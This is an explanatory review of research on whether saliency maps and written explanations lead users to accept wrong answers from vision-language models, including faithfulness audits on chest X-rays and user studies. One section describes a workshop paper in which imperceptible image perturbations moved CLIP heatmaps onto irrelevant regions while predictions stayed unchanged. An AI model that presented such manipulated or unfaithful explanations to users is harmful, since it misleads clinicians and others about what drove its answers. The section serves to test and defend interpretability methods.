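# Whether explanations raise user trust in incorrect predictions of vision-language models

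## What does it mean for an explanation to raise trust in a wrong answer?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and some text and produces text or a label, such as the answer to a question about a photograph or the name of a disease on a scan. Developers often have the system show a reason beside its answer, hoping that users will find the evidence when the answer is right and notice the flaw when it is wrong. Experiments can test whether users do this, but the question is easy to confuse because words like "trust" and "convincing" cover several things that researchers measure separately.

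In one case from *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024), doctors and medical students saw a chest X-ray with a VLM's incorrect suggestion of alveolar haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the small air sacs of the lung. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a heatmap marking part of the image, a short written reason, or both. Radiologists had rated the explanations for this case highly for accuracy, and participants who saw them were more inclined to accept the wrong finding.

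The heatmap is a highlight, meaning any explanation that marks regions of an image with colour or a box. More exactly, it is a saliency map, which scores each region for its supposed importance to the model's output. A separate procedure computes those scores and can get them wrong. A written explanation gives a reason in ordinary language. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasons that a VLM writes before it answers, so that the answer builds on them, from justifications that it writes afterwards. The X-ray model generated its finding first and then a sentence to justify it, so it would have written a justification for pneumonia if that had been its finding.

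### Faithful, plausible, correct

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers on language models repeatedly conflated the two, and that this was dangerous. They imagined a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing in favor of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

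Kayser and colleagues also measured explanation correctness, which is how well an explanation's content matches the image. Three radiologists scored it from 1 to 7.

The haemorrhage case, with some invented detail, shows that an explanation can be correct, plausible or faithful without being all three. Suppose the written explanation points to a hazy patch in the lower right lung. The patch is there, so a radiologist scores the sentence as correct and a clinician finds it convincing, although the patch was caused by pneumonia and not bleeding. If the model picked its label because of a marker that a technician left at the edge of the film, the explanation is correct and plausible but not faithful. A heatmap over that marker would be faithful, and a clinician who saw it would rightly dismiss the suggested diagnosis. Alternatively, the model might have mistaken the shadow of a rib for a hazy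 patch and mentioned a patch at that spot. That sentence is faithful but false of the image, and it will convince anyone who does not check. A remark that the heart is of normal size could be correct but would not persuade anyone of haemorrhage.

Kayser and colleagues sorted cases into four categories by the correctness of the answer and of the explanation. A wrong answer with a largely correct explanation is "misleading", as in the haemorrhage case. A wrong answer with a poor explanation is "revealing", because mistakes in the explanation can expose the mistake in the answer. A right answer is "convincing" when the explanation is largely correct and "confusing" when it is not. ("Convincing" is only a category name here, not a measure of how persuasive people found the explanation.) For developers, this means that a more accurate explanation is an improvement only if the answer is right.

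People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions does not help either. They describe a fictional text system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, yet no highlight reflects anything the system did. Usefulness is therefore a separate property, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists as "utility" beside the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so deviates from it somewhere.

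Plausibility varies with the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning or invented detail. A plausibility score from lay raters therefore does not apply to clinicians, and one from clinicians who are not radiologists may not apply to radiologists.

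One more measure has a name that invites confusion. Visual fidelity, which He and colleagues introduced, is a score for whether the details in a written explanation are really in the image. A language model turns the explanation into a set of yes-or-no questions, each about one visual detail, and a second model answers them by looking at the picture. The score is simply

visual fidelity = (number of "yes" answers) ÷ (number of questions).

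In one worked example, a VLM is asked for the time of day in a photograph. It answers "noon" when the correct answer is "afternoon", and justifies this by a clock on a building and by shadows that supposedly show the sun at its peak. The explanation does not give the time on the clock. Its visual fidelity score is 0.50, meaning the checking model could confirm only half of its details. Its automatic score for agreement with common sense, which ignores the image, is 0.88. Visual fidelity compares the explanation with the image, not with the workings of the VLM, so despite its name it is closer to an automated version of explanation correctness than to faithfulness.

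### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's stated belief that an answer or a system is right, while reliance is whether the user accepts or overrules the answer. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) treats questionnaires as measures of trust and behaviour as a measure of reliance. It warns that explainable AI researchers risk measuring one and drawing conclusions about the other.

Trust and reliance can differ. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in their review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, that a person with no alternative may rely on a system they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) did roughly this. One called AI terrible at mathematics but still named it as the only option when stuck at two in the morning. The students also consulted human experts less than AI, even though they trusted the experts more. A questionnaire at the end of a session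 usually asks about the system as a whole, so an explanation may lead a user to accept a few particular errors without affecting their questionnaire answers. A user may also accept a wrong answer because they had already reached it themselves, which would count as reliance even though the system didn't influence them.

Stated beliefs can also be wrong. Participants in the X-ray study judged the model with heatmaps to be on average 17% less accurate than the model with written explanations, although Kayser and colleagues had made all their models equally accurate. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about images of documents. Participants agreed, at 5.76 on a seven-point scale, that they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong, but people do not always check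 what they say they would. Participants also reliably told right predictions from wrong ones. This finding deserves more weight because it concerns behaviour, and it is a reason not to assume that explanations can only make people more likely to accept an answer.

Overreliance is usually attributed to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against available evidence. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" only for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Someone who always follows a very accurate system does well but does not rely on it appropriately under this definition.

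### Three claims that sound alike

"Explanations raise trust in wrong answers" can stand for any of three claims, and each needs its own comparison.

The simplest meaning is that users accept wrong answers more often when they see an explanation. To test this, researchers take only the wrong answers and compare the share that users accept with and without the explanation. This share is the false acceptance rate, which He and colleagues call the rate of falsely believing incorrect predictions. The baseline has to be the same answer without an explanation, rather than no AI help at all, because an answer alone already influences people.

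A stronger claim is that explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers *more than* acceptance of right ones. Testing this requires measuring acceptance of right and wrong answers, each with and without the explanation. If acceptance of both rises by the same amount, the explanation has made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

Another claim, about plausibility, is that explanations of wrong answers are more convincing than explanations of right ones. Testing it requires people to rate both kinds of explanation, but does not require a condition without explanations. The images should be similarly difficult for both kinds, because VLMs tend to go wrong on hard images and users may be easier to convince when they cannot see the answer for themselves.

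People often cite evidence for one of these claims as support for another. Herrewijnen and colleagues, for instance, cite work in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was incorrect. This finding fits the claim that explanations raise acceptance of errors, but it does not show that explanations are more persuasive when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Explanations of wrong answers could be less persuasive than explanations of right ones and still do harm, provided that people accept wrong answers more often with a weak explanation than with none.

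### One hundred answers

In a hypothetical example, a VLM gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. Kayser and colleagues also built 70% accuracy into their experiment. One group of users judges the answers alone, and a comparable group judges them with explanations.

| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 56 (80%) | 63 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 12 (40%) | 18 (60%) |
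| Correct decisions, of 100 | 74 | 75 |

Counting both right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, users made 56 + 18 = 74 correct decisions without explanations and 63 + 12 = 75 with them. Total accuracy therefore rose slightly, but the false acceptance rate rose from 40% to 60%. With explanations, users accepted seven more right answers and six more wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does, and on a chest X-ray, an error may do much more harm than an unnecessary second look.

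The total number of correct decisions also depends on how often the model is right. If acceptance rates stay the same but half of the answers are wrong, explanations lower the number of correct decisions from 70 to 65 in 100. When 90 of 100 answers are right, they raise it from 78 to 85. In this example, explanations increase total accuracy only when the model is right more than two thirds of the time, because the ten-point gain on right answers must outweigh the twenty-point loss on wrong ones. An experimenter's mix of right and wrong answers can therefore determine whether the same explanations appear to help or hurt.

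Signal detection theory offers a way round this. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating the search for faulty AI outputs as a detection task, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the idea to advice. Picture each answer as leaving the user with an impression, weaker or stronger, that it is right. Right answers leave stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The user accepts whatever passes some threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, and the response bias, c, is the position of the threshold:

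d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right answers accepted, and F is the false acceptance rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 40% becomes −0.253. A d′ of zero means the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting answers.

Without explanations, d′ = 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10. With them, d′ = 1.282 − 0.253, or about 1.03, a drop well within chance for 100 answers. Bias shifts much more, from about −0.29 to about −0.77. Users who see explanations are more willing to accept the model's answers, right or wrong, but no better at telling them apart.

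Explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers here from 40% to 60%, and acceptance of right answers from 80% to 90%. In percentage points, the increase was larger for wrong answers, at 20 against 10. In odds, the two increases were equal. The odds of accepting a wrong answer rose from 2:3 to 3:2, and the odds of accepting a right answer rose from 4:1 to 9:1, both a factor of 2.25. The results differ by scale because acceptance of right answers started at 80% and had little room to grow. A paper that reports only one scale can therefore use the same data to support or deny the claim that explanations raise acceptance more for wrong answers, so the four raw rates matter more than any single test of significance.

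One experiment found something close to this pattern. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. A control group worked unaided, while other groups got a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, alone or with an explanation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between groups, but the threshold did. Compared with the control group, c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. Most of the shift therefore came with the recommendation. The explanation seems to have added to it, but both figures are comparisons with the unaided group and each has a standard error of 0.06, so the extra 0.15 is suggestive at best. The task was also a word puzzle, and a "hit" meant spotting a real theme, not accepting a right answer from the AI.

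Berger and colleagues looked for the same kind of shift in older data from 16 conditions in which people received explanations while judging reviews or skin lesions. They found no clear overall pattern in discrimination or bias. Their rates count only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI, so they are far lower than those in the invented example. Across their ten main datasets, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. A false acceptance rate of 20% in one study and 60% in another may therefore differ only because the second study also counted people who had agreed with the AI from the start.

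## Do highlighted regions show what the model actually used?

A highlight beside an answer suggests that the marked part of the image led the model to that answer. The highlight is faithful if it did, and researchers can test this by changing the image and seeing whether the answer changes. Two audits from 2026 ran such tests on chest X-rays, and most of the highlights did badly. The usual methods for making highlights measure quite different things, so the results are easier to understand with some knowledge of how highlights are made.

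### How software makes a highlight

A VLM cuts an image into a grid of patches and converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that it processes alongside word tokens. MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM that both audits tested, uses 256 image tokens in a 16 × 16 grid. To produce each word of its answer, the model mixes information from the earlier tokens, giving each a weight. These weights are called attention, and they add up to one in each mixing step. The simplest highlight colours each patch according to the weight from an answer token to that patch. A VLM has many layers, each with several separate sets of weights called heads, so someone has to choose which to use. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, combine all of them and lay the result over the patch grid.

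Attention maps take little extra compute because the model has already calculated the weights. But a weight measures only how much of a patch's token went into the mix, not what the token contained or whether it pushed the answer towards yes or no. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes attention from text to image as a common but often unfaithful stand-in for a model's focus. Some methods try to fix this. Attention rollout multiplies the weights from layer to layer to follow information through the network. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) rate each patch by how much it directly adds to the score of the generated word, and drop patches that lower it. They concede that their maps, which leave out indirect effects, may be less faithful than maps from slower methods.

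Grad-CAM uses gradients, which measure how much the answer's score would change if some number inside the network changed slightly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter k in the last such layer produces a coarse grid of values, Aᵏ, with high values wherever the filter responds. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the answer's score y over all grid positions to get an importance weight for the filter. It then adds up the grids, each multiplied by its weight:

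αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Z is the number of grid positions. ReLU sets negative values to zero, leaving only evidence in favour of the answer. Selvaraju and colleagues used networks with a 14 × 14 grid, which software has to enlarge to cover the full image. That enlargement creates the smooth blobs of colour in a typical heatmap, and their edges do not trace anything the model detected.

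Integrated gradients starts from a blank image, either black or of average brightness, and fades in the real one in small steps. It measures how sensitive the answer's score is to each pixel at every step, then adds up these measurements across the steps. Measuring only at the final image could miss a pixel whose effect had already levelled off.

Masking methods need no access to the inside of the model. Occlusion moves a small square across the image and records how far the answer's probability changes at each position. RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides many random parts of the image at once, over and over, and gives each pixel λ the score

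S(λ) ≈ [1 / (N · E[M])] Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) is the answer's score when mask i is applied to image I. Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if the mask leaves pixel λ visible and 0 if it hides it, N is the number of masks, and E[M] is the average share of the image left visible. A pixel scores highly if the answer's score tends to stay high when that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues applied this method to a classifier that had reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map highlighted the one black sheep, which explained the error.

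A developer can also ask the VLM for a box. *DRAGON* (2026), a benchmark of questions about diagrams, requires models to output boxes around the regions that justify an answer. The model generates the box coordinates the same way as the rest of its reply, and the procedure doesn't tie them to the computation that led to the answer. A requested box is therefore more like a written justification than a measurement of what the model used.

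### Testing a highlight against the model

Petsiuk and colleagues argued that checking whether a highlight falls where an expert would look cannot test faithfulness, because a model may recognise a car by the road beneath it. A map that marked the road would then correctly show what the model used, but would score lower when compared with a human's box around the car.

Their alternative was to alter the image in the order that the map suggests. In the deletion test, software removes the most highlighted pixels first and tracks the probability p of the original answer as the removed fraction t grows from 0 to 1. In the insertion test, it starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the most highlighted pixels first. Each score is the area under the resulting curve:

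deletion = ∫₀¹ p_removed(t) dt  (lower is better)

insertion = ∫₀¹ p_added(t) dt  (higher is better)

If the map has found the pixels that matter, the probability falls quickly in the deletion test and rises quickly in the insertion test.

Another test compares the map with an occlusion map, patch by patch, using Spearman's rank correlation. Take an invented image of four patches and an answer with a probability of 0.90:

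| Patch | Attention | Fall in probability when hidden | Rank by attention | Rank by fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.02 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.10 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.40 | 4 | 1 |

With d as the difference between a patch's two ranks and n as the number of patches, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 18) / (4 × 15) = −0.8

A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In this example, the brightest patch hardly matters and the dimmest matters most.

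We can calculate a deletion score from the same numbers if we assume that the drops in probability add up. Removing patches in order of attention lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.68, 0.58 and then 0.18, and the area under this curve is 0.67. Removing them in order of their real effect lowers it to 0.50 after one patch, and the area is 0.39. For insertion, the attention order scores 0.41 and the real-effect order scores 0.70. The attention map does worse on both tests, since a better map has a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score.

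Two further measures compare the map with an expert's annotation. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its single brightest point lies inside the expert's region, and the result is hits ÷ (hits + misses). The other measure is the share of saliency inside the expert's mask:

share = (saliency inside the mask) ÷ (saliency in the whole image)

Suppose a radiologist has outlined patch A. The attention map counts as a hit, and 0.4 of its attention falls on patch A, well above the 0.25 that an even spread would give. The map passes both comparisons with the radiologist's outline, even though patch A contributed almost nothing to the answer.

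Not all researchers keep this distinction. Gong and colleagues use the share of a model's map that falls inside human-drawn boxes as a training reward, and treat a high share as a sign of faithful reasoning. *DRAGON* likewise treats agreement with annotated boxes as a direct test of it. A model trained for such agreement will produce maps that look right to people. It takes a separate test to show whether the model's answers also depend on the marked regions, and Gong and colleagues do run deletion and insertion tests for this.

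Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, even when they share a name. Gong and colleagues report the model's confidence after removing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. *DEX-AR* (2026) tracks perplexity, which rises as the model gives a text lower probability, so a higher deletion score is better there. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion favours sharp maps, because removing a few well-chosen patches makes the probability drop fast, while insertion favours more spread-out ones. It prefers deletion because the early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion from a black canvas starts far from any real one. Researchers still apply both tests to current VLMs, as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does with Qwen3-VL-8B.

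### Attention maps on chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, asked VLMs yes-or-no questions about whether a finding was present on a chest X-ray. They compared the heatmaps with radiologists' boxes on 637 PadChest cases, finer radiologist outlines on 643 CheXlocalize cases, and occlusion maps.

The study mainly tested MedGemma-4B, in its original form and in two versions that earlier work had fine-tuned to give the same answer when a question is reworded. Fine-tuning had adjusted five layers in one version and all 34 in the other. The study also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose VLM, and two models for chest X-rays, LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent. As controls, it used two conventional classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, with Grad-CAM heatmaps, because if these failed as well, the fault might lie in the tests.

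On the PadChest boxes, base MedGemma's attention did slightly worse than chance. Its coverage of the radiologist's box was 0.037, compared with 0.042 for the same box shifted, 0.048 for a box of random size and 0.052 for a random box far away. Neither fine-tuning nor the choice of layers changed the pattern.

On CheXlocalize, no method put more than 22% of a VLM's saliency inside the radiologist's mask. In the pointing game, Qwen3-VL never hit the mask. MedGemma's raw attention hit it 7.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 42.9% of the time after all layers were fine-tuned. Attention multiplied by its gradient hit it up to 51% of the time.

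The 22% ceiling is weaker evidence against the VLM maps than it seems. Lesions are often small and heatmaps are coarse, so even a decent map will extend past the lesion's outline. One of the classifier controls put about 21% of its saliency inside the masks and hit them 37.5% of the time, no better than the best VLM maps on these raw figures. Sadanandan and Behzadan count the classifiers as passing because the classifiers' maps clearly beat shuffled maps on every measure. But the best VLM version also beat shuffled maps on at least one measure for eight of the ten conditions.

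The occlusion test addresses faithfulness more directly. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each image patch in grey, one at a time, and recorded the change in the model's margin (how strongly it favoured its answer). The table gives the rank correlation between the attention map and the resulting occlusion map on PadChest, then the share of each map inside the radiologist's box.

| Model | Rank correlation | Attention inside box | Occlusion effect inside box |
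|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | −0.050 | 0.085 | 0.147 |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.066 | 0.005 |

The MedGemma and Qwen3-VL correlations are all negative, with confidence intervals that exclude zero, but they are tiny. Even at −0.168, the ranking by attention accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the ranking by effect, so a clinician could not find the evidence by looking at the dim areas of the heatmap instead.

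Hiding parts of the radiologist's box affected MedGemma's answers more than its attention would suggest, so the model used the right region more than its heatmap showed. Qwen3-VL used that region less than its heatmap showed, with about 20% of its attention but only 3% of the occlusion effect falling inside the box. A reader would find Qwen3-VL's heatmap more reassuring than MedGemma's, although the region it marks had less effect on the answer.

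LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is a doubtful exception because the model hardly used the images. It gave the same answer from the text alone in 99.1% of cases. Hiding patches therefore changed very little, and the slight correlation is between attention and effects that were close to zero. Sadanandan and Behzadan also cite the 0.005 share in the last column, but this is weaker evidence because a low share inside the box could also mean that the model relied on another part of the image.

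Other ways of making a heatmap from MedGemma did no better. Raw attention had correlations between −0.20 and −0.26 with an occlusion map that counted changes in the margin in either direction. Attention rollout, attention times gradient and integrated gradients had similar correlations. Winsor-CAM, which is related to Grad-CAM, had a correlation near zero. RISE had one of about +0.01, because random masking barely changed the models' answers and the maps were almost uniform.

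On 300 questions from another dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were positive instead of negative, at +0.061, +0.061 and +0.053. Across datasets, attention therefore consistently had almost no relation to which patches matter, rather than a negative one.

CheXagent does not make its attention to the image available, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the model without a heatmap. They hid the region a radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with that of hiding a random region of equal size. The difference was 0.038 on PadChest, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 0.568 on VinDr-CXR. The model thus relied on the annotated region in VinDr-CXR but apparently not in PadChest, so a hospital could not assume that a result from someone else's images applies to its own.

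Sadanandan and Behzadan claim only that looking at these heatmaps is not a reliable way to check what the model used, not that every VLM explanation fails or that the classifiers are better clinical tools. They add that patches in a 16 × 16 grid can be too coarse for small abnormalities, that memory limits forced them to use an 8 × 8 grid for Qwen3-VL, and that models with a built-in component for marking regions might do better. Some conditions were also rare in the outlined images, which included eight cases of collapsed lung and one lung lesion.

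### Editing the evidence out of the image

Comparing a heatmap with an expert's box only tests faithfulness if the model really used what is in the box. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, dealt with this by selecting cases where they could show that it had. They took findings that experts had boxed in three datasets and turned each into a question of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?". A case stayed in the set for a given model only if it met three conditions:

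- The model answered the question correctly.
- Its answer flipped when RadEdit, an AI image editor for X-rays, repainted the boxed region so that the finding disappeared.
- Its answer stayed the same when RadEdit made similar edits everywhere outside the box.

Six open VLMs went through this filter: two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two of Gemma3, and two releases of MedGemma. The 6,170 questions and six models made about 37,000 question-model pairs. Of these, 1,880 (roughly 5%) passed when the models answered directly, and 2,060 passed when the models reasoned step by step first.

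The filter discarded many correct answers. Gemma3-4B answered about 85% of the questions from the ImaGenome dataset correctly, but only 3% of the questions passed the whole filter. Every question asked about a finding that experts had marked on that image, so the right answer was apparently always yes. A model that tends to answer yes would therefore score well without using the region. Some discarded answers may have had a sounder basis, because a model can also use evidence outside the box.

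Xiong and colleagues then converted the maps from 11 existing methods into boxes and measured their overlap with the experts' boxes using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The table gives IoU in per cent for some methods, with direct answers, averaged over the six models. MedFocus is their own method.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
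|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Attention from one selected head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Box requested from the model | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

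Among existing methods, attention weighted by gradients scored best on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR. In every dataset, its boxes contained practically all of the expert's region, but most of the area they marked was outside it. This suggests that the boxes covered nearly the whole image, which makes them unhelpful.

Part of the failure comes from converting heatmaps into boxes. With a cut-off tuned separately for each method and model, the average IoU rose from 14.0% to 25.3% for the attention head, from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. All three remained well below MedFocus's average of 37.9%. The heatmap a user sees also depends on the chosen cut-off and colour scale, and these results suggest that this choice can matter as much as the method.

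MedFocus works with anatomy instead of single pixels. It locates 11 regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching the X-ray to a normal one on which those regions are already marked. It blacks out each region's box in turn, along with some pairs such as both lungs, and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes:

Δ = Σₜ max(0, log p(yₜ | original image) − log p(yₜ | masked image))

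The sum runs over the tokens yₜ of the answer, with the question and the earlier tokens held fixed. MedFocus highlights the region with the largest Δ and turns its name into a short written explanation. If no region makes enough difference, MedFocus marks the entire image, which at least shows the user that no single region stood out.

On ImaGenome, MedFocus beats the best existing method by 15 percentage points, but its 11 regions come from ImaGenome's own annotations, which gives it an advantage there. On VinDR-CXR, it beats plain occlusion by only about one point, and 84% of the area it marks lies outside the expert's boxes. When asked about a nodule, it tends to mark a whole lung. The whole lung may be the region the answer depended on, but marking it does little to help a clinician find the nodule.

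Xiong and colleagues scored the methods only on correct answers, because they saw no reliable way to define the right highlight for an incorrect one. This leaves a larger gap on the question of trust in errors. They also ran MedFocus on the questions that models got wrong, and its regions generally overlapped less with the experts' boxes there than in the filtered cases. This hints that a misplaced highlight might sometimes be a sign of an error, though a model can also mark the right place and answer wrongly.

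### Moving the heatmap without changing the answer

Both audits used ordinary images, and nobody was trying to mislead. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined deliberate interference with models based on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Changes too slight for a person to notice moved the heatmap onto irrelevant parts of the picture while the model's prediction stayed the same. This worked for several versions of CLIP and several heatmap methods. Attacks designed to change predictions did not have the same effect on heatmaps, even when they altered the image far more.

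These images were contrived, so the result gives no estimate of how often an ordinary heatmap is wrong. It does show that a developer who finds a model's answers stable under small disturbances cannot assume its highlights are stable too, and would have to test them separately. The experiment covered only correct predictions with misleading maps, and did not test whether someone could place a convincing highlight beside a wrong answer.

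### Could the tests be at fault?

Most of these tests hide part of an image, and an X-ray with a grey or black square on it is unlike anything the model normally gets. The model's answer may then change because of the square, not because of what it hides. Petsiuk and colleagues raised this problem, noting that if the insertion test adds an oval area to a plain background, a classifier may report a balloon. They therefore inserted pixels into a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what is behind a small blur.

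Both audits include some protection against this. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills for the hidden patches and found no positive correlation with any of them. CheXagent's measured reliance on the radiologist's box in VinDr-CXR was stronger with blur, at 0.692, than with grey. When Xiong and colleagues blacked out another box of the same size elsewhere in the image, the original answer kept an average probability of 0.57, compared with 0.22 when they blacked out the region MedFocus had chosen. This comparison slightly favours MedFocus, because it chooses the region that affects the answer most when blacked out.

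To decide which region mattered, Xiong and colleagues used RadEdit to paint plausible healthy tissue inside a box, rather than covering it with black squares. The same kind of editing outside the box did not change the model's answer. The existing methods still missed the region. Occlusion and RISE rely on black squares, so odd-looking images may have spoiled their maps. But this cannot explain the poor scores for attention and Grad-CAM, which are computed from the model's response to the unedited X-ray.

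Hiding one small patch at a time can miss evidence that appears in several places. If a disease affects both lungs, the answer may not change because the other patches still show the disease. Every patch then looks unimportant, and even a faithful map of the diseased area would correlate poorly with the occlusion map. Rank correlations for the classifier controls could have shown how serious this problem is, but Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report them. The controls passed the comparison with radiologists' outlines, and DenseNet also passed an insertion test, but it beat a random map by only 0.024. No VLM showed a larger effect. So the near-zero correlations might partly reflect the test's limitations. Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by editing the whole annotated region at once, even when it includes several affected areas.

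Attention has also done better on other kinds of image. Hutchinson and colleagues report that a deletion test supports the faithfulness of their attention maps for questions about charts, where a single label or bar often contains the whole answer. Gong and colleagues compared several methods on everyday photographs, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When they removed the 30% of pixels that raw attention ranked highest, the model kept 73.5% of its confidence in its original caption, on a scale where a blank image is 0% and the full image is 100%. When they used their own map instead, it kept 50.3%. Heatmaps for the same model, photograph and caption can therefore differ widely in faithfulness, and the user normally sees only one.

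## Do explanations make lay users accept more wrong answers about images?

A heatmap that highlights the wrong part of an image does harm only if it changes what people do with the model's answer. Researchers began testing this on members of the public around 2020, using image classifiers, which assign a label or a number to a picture but cannot answer questions about it. Although that technology is dated, one of the early experiments is still among the cleanest tests of whether heatmaps lead people to follow wrong predictions, and it found no sign that they do. Experiments with VLMs have mostly used written explanations, and their results are more worrying.

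### Good and bad heatmaps beside the same prediction

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked people to guess a person's age from a photograph. The 1,058 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and the best guessers earned a bonus. The experiment randomly divided them into groups of about 83. One group guessed unaided, another saw a classifier's prediction of the age, and three more saw the same classifier's prediction with a heatmap of varying quality:

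- The "strong" map came from the classifier that made the prediction. It used integrated gradients and mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face.
- The "spurious" map came from a second classifier, trained on photographs whose backgrounds grew brighter with the person's age. It often marked the background as well as the face.
- The "random" map consisted of blobs near the edge of the photograph and had nothing to do with the face or with any classifier.

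The predictions all came from one classifier, so any difference between these groups had to come from the heatmaps. Chu and colleagues defined trust as the distance in years between a participant's guess and the prediction. This distance actually measures reliance, and a smaller distance means greater reliance.

| Group | Average error of guesses (years) | Change in distance from the prediction, compared with prediction alone (years, 95% interval) |
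|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction alone | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and strong map | 8.0 | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) |

Seeing the model's prediction made people's guesses about two years more accurate. Adding a heatmap made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance, regardless of the heatmap's quality.

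This design can test whether explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers because it includes a group that saw the prediction without a map. Chu and colleagues looked separately at photographs where the classifier was far off, and split those cases by whether the participant's guess was better or worse than average. In both sets, the strong map changed the distance between guesses and the prediction by 0.1 years. The intervals extended roughly a year and a half in either direction, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The strong map also didn't seem to increase acceptance of bad predictions more than good ones. Its largest estimated effect was in cases where the prediction was good. It brought guesses 1.1 years closer to the prediction, but this could have been due to chance.

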